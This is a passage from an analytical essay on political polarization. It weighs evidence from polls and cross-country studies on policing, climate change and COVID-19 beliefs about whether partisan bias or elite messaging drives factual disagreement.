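| Thought the murder charge was appropriate or too lenient | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| Thought the charge was too lenient | 64% | 29% | 35 |
| Thought the killing reflected a broader problem | 86% | 47% | 39 |

The gap in interpretation was large, but it had narrowed since the police killings of unarmed Black men in 2014. By the Post's figures, the share who saw a broader problem rose from 19% to 47% among Republicans and from 65% to 86% among Democrats, which reduced the gap from 46 points to 39. Both groups moved in the same direction, which resembles parallel updating.

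The shift among Republicans may have been shallow, though. In another YouGov poll from early June, two-thirds of Republicans still regarded the deaths of Black Americans at the hands of police as isolated incidents. At the end of the month, PRRI, a research organisation, found that the events had not changed Republicans' attitudes. Republicans may have been more willing to see a wider problem in a killing they had just watched than in such deaths in general.

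Neither death is strong evidence of how common such events are. Suppose the police mistreat people in this way either 50 times a year or 1,000 times, and that each case has a 5% chance of producing a notorious video. The chance of at least one such video in a year is about 92% with 50 cases and almost 100% with 1,000. The likelihood ratio is about 1.08, so such a video should hardly change anyone's opinion about which figure is right. People who called either death typical were mostly expressing what they already believed about the police, although in Floyd's case they could also draw on other killings, research and personal experience.

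The reversal between the two cases therefore does not prove double standards. Someone who already has good evidence that the police discriminate against Black people, and little evidence that they discriminate against white people, can reasonably treat Floyd's death as part of a pattern and Nowak's as an exception. Someone with the opposite beliefs can reasonably do the reverse. But the earlier beliefs still need explaining, and they are partly factual. Interpretive polarization may be factual polarization about how often something happens, which few people can judge from their own knowledge.

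Britons disagree about how often police discriminate. In an August 2026 YouGov survey, 28% of white adults thought the police were stricter with white people, and 21% thought they were more lenient. Among ethnic minority adults, 45% thought the police were more lenient with white people. Reform UK supporters, followed by Conservatives, were the most likely to think the police were too strict with white people. Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters were more likely to think the police were stricter with Black people and Muslims.

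Official figures do not resolve this disagreement. Both camps can accept that Black people in the UK are more than twice as likely as white people to be arrested, but one can attribute the difference to discrimination and the other to differences in offending.

Opinions about the police can also change quickly. Stevens (2026), in *One in three Britons fear 'two-tier policing' after Henry Nowak murder*, reports a June 2026 poll in which 34% thought the police favoured ethnic minorities, double the share two years earlier. Values are unlikely to have changed that much, so politicians, commentators and news coverage probably account for more of the rise.

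### Where fact-checkers cannot follow

Bias may be easier to maintain in interpretations than in factual beliefs. The claim that an event is a symptom of national decline is much harder to disprove than a claim about last year's crime figures. Williams says that the idea of an oppressive two-tier system lets people take in facts that support it and screen out facts that do not. If interpretations resist evidence in this way, experiments that find people responding sensibly to facts may be measuring the part of political belief where bias matters least.

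Research by Marietta, Barker and two colleagues offers some support for this. Before California's 2016 Democratic primary, they showed people a fact-check that put a candidate in a better light. The candidate's critics mostly kept their opinion, and many people came to think worse of fact-checkers. The result concerns judgments of a candidate, so it does not contradict the evidence that corrections usually improve factual beliefs. Critics who accepted the correction could still have found other reasons for their view.

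Fact-checkers also have to choose which claims to examine. Marietta and Barker compared three American fact-checking organisations and found meaningful differences in the subjects they covered and the conclusions they reached. Someone who trusts all three may still get a different picture of politics depending on which one she reads.

Renée DiResta, in *Keep the Cat Memes Flowing*, accepts most of Williams's argument but adds that politicians often supply interpretations on purpose. In September 2024 JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president, spread a false rumour that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The city manager had told Vance's staff it was baseless, and the state's Republican governor rejected it. Vance conceded that the rumours might prove false but encouraged his followers to keep sharing jokes about them. He later said he would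 "create stories" if that made the media pay attention to Americans' suffering.

In a poll several weeks later, 42% of Ohio Republicans said the claim about pets was true, 29% said it was false and 26% were unsure. DiResta argues that followers who gave up that claim could still see Springfield as proof that immigration was ruining American towns. A fact-check could therefore correct the rumour without changing the larger belief.

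DiResta thinks that factions on the left supply interpretations in the same way, and that respected institutions sometimes put advocacy before accuracy. During the pandemic in June 2020, for example, over a thousand public health workers signed a letter saying that protests they supported should be treated differently from other large gatherings. Their critics could cite the letter as a reason to dismiss later advice.

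She also points out that some disputes are about facts, such as whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. *America's political polarization is driving its hunger for fake news*, in the Butler Eagle, reports that only 38% of Republicans accept the result, and that about a third of Democrats believe the attempts to assassinate Trump were staged.

Investigators can also check parts of an interpretation. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates complaints against the police in England and Wales, announced in July that two officers in the Nowak case were under investigation for possible gross misconduct (IOPC, 2026). It is also investigating whether the race or religion of Nowak or the Digwa family affected the officers' decisions, which is the main factual question between the two camps. An answer would help explain why the two officers acted as they did that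 night. To learn whether the case was typical, researchers would need to compare how the police treat people of different races in many similar incidents.

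## Comparisons between countries, decades and topics

Most research on factual polarization covers the United States since about 2000, when hostile parties, partisan television and quarrelling leaders were all present. Comparisons with other countries, earlier decades and less contested subjects show what happens when some of these are missing.

### The argument from variation

People reason in much the same way in Canada as in the United States. But how much political camps disagree about facts varies a great deal between countries and between subjects, and a shared flaw in reasoning cannot by itself explain that variation.

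A defender of the general-bias theory can accept this and reply that bias multiplies existing differences. Suppose the messages partisans hear would put unbiased people 4 points apart on some claim in Country A and 20 points apart in Country B. If the same bias multiplies each gap by 2.5, surveys will show gaps of 10 and 50 points. Without the bias, the difference between the countries would be 16 points instead of 40. If B's partisans heard the same messages as A's, the difference would disappear.

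Comparisons can test whether bias alone is enough to create a gap in beliefs between opposing sides. If it is, a gap should open even where leaders agree and everyone hears similar news. If bias only amplifies differences in the messages each side hears, the gap there should be close to zero, and elsewhere it should grow and shrink with those differences. But the beliefs of unbiased people would follow the messages too. To detect amplification, researchers have to know how far a message would move unbiased people and check whether it moves people further when it favours their side. In Michael Thaler's experiment, Americans trusted uninformative messages about nine points more when these favoured their party. This suggests some amplification but does not show whether the amount varies between countries.

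The amount of bias could well vary between countries. If party loyalty triggers the bias, people should be more biased where they feel more strongly about the parties, and the strength of those feelings differs from country to country.

### Dislike of opponents in twelve democracies

In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), the economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro combined 149 surveys from twelve rich democracies over about four decades. They converted people's feelings about each party to a scale from 0 to 100, and measured affective polarization as how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the others. In the United States, this gap rose from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020.

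| Country | Average change per decade (points) | Years with a survey |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | 17 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | 6 |
| France | +2.6 | 6 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | 12 |
| Canada | +1.5 | 11 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | 10 |
| Japan | −0.3 | 6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | 10 |
| Britain | −1.1 | 9 |
| Norway | −1.5 | 10 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | 10 |
| Germany | −3.7 | 42 |

Only the rises in the United States and Denmark and the falls in Sweden and Germany are clearly distinguishable from zero. The falls are hardest to reconcile with the idea that human nature drives partisans steadily apart. However, the average trend since 2000 has been upward in every country except Britain and Germany, and steepest in the United States, at 9.3 points per decade. Most of these recent trends rest on few surveys, but a cause shared by many countries since 2000 remains possible.

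The economists also compared these trends with changes in eight factors that might explain them. Affective polarization did not rise more in countries where inequality, trade, online news or the foreign-born share of the population grew more. It tended to rise more where private 24-hour news channels multiplied, where the non-white share of the population grew, where people's ideology came to match their party more closely, and where politicians moved further apart. Only the last of these links was statistically significant, though the link with the non-white share came close.

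In an earlier draft that covered nine countries, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2020) concluded that trends in dislike between political opponents fitted causes distinctive to the United States, such as partisan cable news and growing racial divisions, better than universal ones. This argument from variation between countries concerns dislike, so it does not settle what causes disagreement about facts. For example, Swedes could have grown fonder of their political opponents while disagreeing with them more about crime. Rekker and Harteveld found that hostility and factual disagreement went together among Dutch voters, but they studied a single election and could not show that the two change together over time.

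### Beliefs about the climate in eight countries

Cross-national data on factual gaps are much scarcer. Some of the best come from *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* (Kotz, Giese and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18,281 citizens and 714 politicians in Australia, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that humans are changing the climate. The table gives estimated averages for people moderately to the left and right.

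| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 5.46 | 4.89 | 0.57 |
| Politicians | 6.21 | 4.53 | 1.68 |

The gap between left- and right-leaning citizens was about a third of a standard deviation, so the average left-leaning citizen was more convinced of human influence than roughly 64% of right-leaning ones. Right-leaning citizens were still, on average, on the accepting side of the scale.

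The gap among politicians was three times as wide as among citizens, and politicians on the right were less convinced than right-leaning citizens. If politicians only repeated what their voters thought, they would be no further apart than the voters. This fits the idea that leaders pull the public apart, but it could also arise because people with strong convictions are more likely to enter politics. Some politicians may also doubt the science because they dislike the policies it seems to require. Among politicians, belief in human-caused warming accounted statistically for about two-thirds of the link between left-right position and support for more expensive air tickets, but a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the belief or the support came first.

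In these countries, education did not widen the gap. This weakens the idea that educated people generally use their skills to defend their side, although Rekker and Harteveld found wider gaps among educated Dutch voters.

*An (Un)Holy Trinity* cites a meta-analysis of 171 studies from 56 nations, which found that people who intended to vote for more liberal parties were more likely to believe in climate change. The effect was about twice as large as that of any other demographic variable, but 48% of the studies were American. An analysis of 2008 data found no such divide in formerly communist European countries, where few people were discussing the climate. Researchers who studied Poland in 2017, however, found that conservatives were less supportive of environmental action. The Polish divide may have opened as the subject became more prominent, although the studies asked about different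 things.

The meanings of "left" and "right" also vary between countries. *Political Orientation Moderates the Relationship Between Climate Change Beliefs and Worry* describes research in which northern Europeans were, on average, further left than southern and eastern Europeans on immigration and social issues but further right on economics. A Norwegian and a Czech at the same point on a left-right scale may agree about little, so part of the difference between countries may come from the scale.

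### How climate change became a partisan question in the United States

Early support for action on climate change in the United States came from Republicans as well as Democrats. George H.W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect in his 1988 presidential campaign, and in 1992 he signed the United Nations climate convention. The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in 1990, had set out a scientific consensus that the planet was warming, at least partly because of human activity. During the 1990s, conservative think tanks campaigned to persuade the public that the evidence was highly uncertain.

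The parties' leaders then moved apart. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. But John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, still proposed a legal limit on emissions.

Republican voters have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s, according to *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020). The researchers combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism covering 1986 to 2014, and used a computer to analyse news coverage from the same period. Scepticism rose and fell with the messages from party leaders in the news, especially Democratic leaders. Merkley and Stecula concluded that Republicans had reacted against hearing Democrats speak about the subject, and an experiment with 3,000 Americans gave further evidence that party cues affect what people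 believe.

This finding complicates the usual account, in which voters copy their own leaders. It also raises the question of whether the reaction was biased. A Republican who distrusts Democratic politicians has good reason to ignore their warnings about the climate, but the warnings should make her more doubtful only if she thinks Democrats mostly give them when there is no danger. She might also infer from the Democrats' enthusiasm that her own party takes the opposite view, and then follow her party. The poll results are consistent with either this inference or hostility.

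*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) gives the general-bias theory a partial role, since people may follow their party's signals mechanically, with little regard for accuracy. On this account, party leaders create the difference and a shared habit of mind enlarges it.

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2017), by the political scientist Michael Tesler, compares climate change with evolution, another subject on which many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more doubtful about global warming, but following the news had no effect on their views of evolution. Opinion on climate change also varied with the amount of ideological messaging across periods, countries and experimental groups. Political leaders can therefore create a factual divide,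 but some divides arise without them. Doubts about evolution probably come from religious teaching, which reaches people whether or not politicians mention the subject.

News coverage changed along with the politicians. In the early 2000s, most national newspaper articles on climate change still gave roughly equal attention to believers and doubters. From 2011 to 2022, coverage of the subject roughly quadrupled in the leading national newspapers and rose about two and a half times in state and local ones. As a result, people who rely on local news now read much less about climate change than readers of the national papers.

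Social pressure may still influence opinion more than news does, as Magnus found by a wide margin in a model of American opinion on climate change. The model implies that if only right-wing news were available, people in Democratic counties would become slightly more convinced of climate change, though nobody has observed that situation. The model is compatible with Merkley and Stecula's result if leaders' messages reach many people through friends and relatives.

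Doubt about climate change seems to have been stronger in the United States than elsewhere, as *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* notes. But the divide runs in the same direction in many other countries. *Attitudes to climate change risk* cites a study in which people further to the right worried less about climate change in most European countries. *Gender differences in climate change denial in Sweden* cites a Norwegian survey in which 63% of conservative men did not believe that humans were changing the climate, compared with 36% of everyone else. The influence of American politicians cannot easily explain the divide in Norway. Right-leaning people in many countries dislike regulation, which could make them slower to accept a problem that seems to call for it. Values may explain why doubt is more common on the right, while political leaders and news coverage may explain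 why the American divide opened when it did and grew so wide.

### The pandemic in Canada and the United States

COVID-19 reached Canada and the United States within a week of each other in January 2020, but party leaders in the two countries responded differently. Trump and other prominent Republicans at first played down the danger. For *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (2020), Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues collected over 33,000 tweets that Canadian members of parliament had posted since 1 January and read the 1,260 that mentioned the virus. None suggested that people were exaggerating the threat. Emphasis on social distancing and hand washing was about the same across the three main national parties.

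*The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information* describes a study of tweets about the virus by members of the US Congress. Democrats wrote more about public health and workers, while Republicans wrote more about China, businesses and reopening the economy. The researchers could identify a member's party from the content of a single tweet 76% of the time.

Merkley and colleagues then surveyed 2,499 Canadians in early April. Supporters of the three main parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was, once the analysis accounted for ideology and characteristics such as age and education. But people consistently on the right rated it less serious than people consistently on the left, at 0.71 against 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

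Pickup, Stecula and van der Linden (2020), in *Novel Coronavirus, Old Partisanship*, compared surveys from the two countries in the same weeks.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Canadian Liberals | Canadian Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about the virus | 57% | 43% | 46% | 39% |
| Very or extremely confident that the federal government could protect people | 33% | 69% | 49% | 15% |
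| Average share of listed precautions taken | 46% | 43% | 63% | 59% |

The gap in concern was 14 points in the United States and 7 in Canada. Pickup and colleagues found a gap in Canada partly because, unlike Merkley and colleagues, they did not adjust for ideology, which differs between the parties. But if leaders' messages were the only cause of disagreement, there should have been no gap to adjust. Conservative values may have caused the Canadian gap, or some Canadians may have been listening to American politicians and broadcasters. A general bias could also have widened a small difference that began in either way.

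Supporters of the governing party were more confident in the government than other people were, by about as much in Canada (34 points) as in the United States (36 points). Evidently, people still judge the government by its party even when leaders agree on the danger of a virus.

A third survey, reported in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, suggests a less sharp contrast. In late March 2020, the correlation between conservatism and false beliefs about the virus was 0.31 in the United States, 0.27 in Canada and 0.14 in Britain, and the difference between the United States and Canada was small enough to be chance. The American divide was therefore already substantial in the first weeks. By December, after months in which Americans heard conflicting messages, the American correlation had grown by about two-thirds, to 0.51, and the British one had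 risen to 0.21. The researchers did not survey Canadians again, so these data cannot show whether Canada's smaller elite disagreement would have limited the growth there.

Canada's early consensus partly broke down. In *Regional and temporal patterns of partisan polarization during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yang, Imouza and colleagues (2026) measured how differently people on the left and right tweeted about lockdowns, masks and vaccines from October 2020 to January 2021. The differences were greater in the conservative regions of Canada and, particularly, the United States. American states where tweets about vaccines were more polarized had lower vaccination rates a year later, but this relationship was much weaker among Canadian provinces. Twitter users are more politically engaged than most people, however, and different wording is only indirect evidence of different beliefs.

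### Facts that do not divide the parties

Many factual questions barely divide the two American parties. The table gives some examples from the surveys, with possible reasons.

| Subject | How the parties compared | Why it may not have divided them |
|---|---|---|
| Whether large government debts can harm the economy | 85% of all Americans said they can | Politicians in each party complain about debt when the other party governs |
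| Whether vaccines cause autism (2019) | Supporters of each party were equally likely to believe this false claim | The parties had not taken opposing positions |
| George Floyd's name (2020) | 91% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans knew it | News outlets on every side reported the case |
| How serious a problem crime was, around 1990 to 2000 | Views were similar | Leaders of both parties promised to be tough on crime |
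| Basic science and reasoning (December 2020) | Scores were almost unrelated to party | No policy depends on the answers |

The last row comes from the December survey in *Beliefs About COVID-19*, which included questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. Among people who identified with a party, the correlation between loyalty to the Republicans and a combined score for science knowledge, numeracy and reflective thinking was −0.03.

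On the questions that don't divide the parties, the answer seems neither to help one party blame the other nor to support a policy that only one of them wants. Some of these questions are also easy to check. But a topic can become divisive quickly. A year after Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to blame vaccines for autism, more conservative Americans were clearly less inclined to get a COVID-19 vaccine (the correlation between conservatism and the intention to get one was −0.35). In Britain the correlation was only −0.06.

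*From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity* describes a study of American surveys from 1974 to 2010 in which Republicans began with the highest trust in science and ended with the lowest, while the trust of liberals and moderates hardly changed. It also cites evidence that conservatives trust the sciences that develop new products more than liberals do, but distrust those that study the harm done by industry. A general hostility to science cannot explain either pattern.

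These examples probably understate how much partisans agree. Researchers mostly ask about subjects where they expect a partisan gap, so nobody knows what share of all factual questions divide the parties. Even among the contested questions that Matthew Graham analysed, the two parties' average answers were highly correlated.

A defender of the general-bias theory can say that the bias takes effect only when a question matters to people's political identity, but then the explanation depends on whatever made the question matter.

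### Limits of the comparisons

Twelve countries are very few for testing eight possible causes. Even if all eight were unrelated to affective polarization and varied independently, there would be about an 8% chance that at least one would correlate with it as closely as the divisions between politicians did. The factors also tend to change together. In the United States, partisan cable channels, the internet, more ideologically uniform parties and a more divided Congress all emerged within a few decades, so comparing trends cannot separate their effects.

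Measurement adds to the uncertainty. For Switzerland, whose trend is closest to that of the United States, the six surveys are compatible with anything from a fall in polarization of 2.4 points per decade to a rise of 12.6. When Boxell and colleagues counted only the two largest parties in each country, Canada's trend changed from a rise to a fall.

Leaders also follow voters. Canadian politicians may have agreed about COVID-19 partly because few of their supporters wanted to hear that it was harmless. Boxell and colleagues acknowledge that hostility among voters may push politicians apart, as well as the other way around. They add that some of the growing distance between American politicians, including the realignment of the parties in the South after the civil rights era, seems to have begun at least partly with leaders' strategic choices.

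The best evidence on whether leaders shape their audiences' opinions or follow them comes from cases where a leader's message changes for reasons unrelated to those opinions, or where researchers decide who hears it. Experiments on party cues meet this standard but last only minutes. The broadcasts of Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson in early 2020 come close to meeting it and lasted weeks. No comparable study has followed people's factual beliefs in several countries through the years in which a subject becomes partisan.
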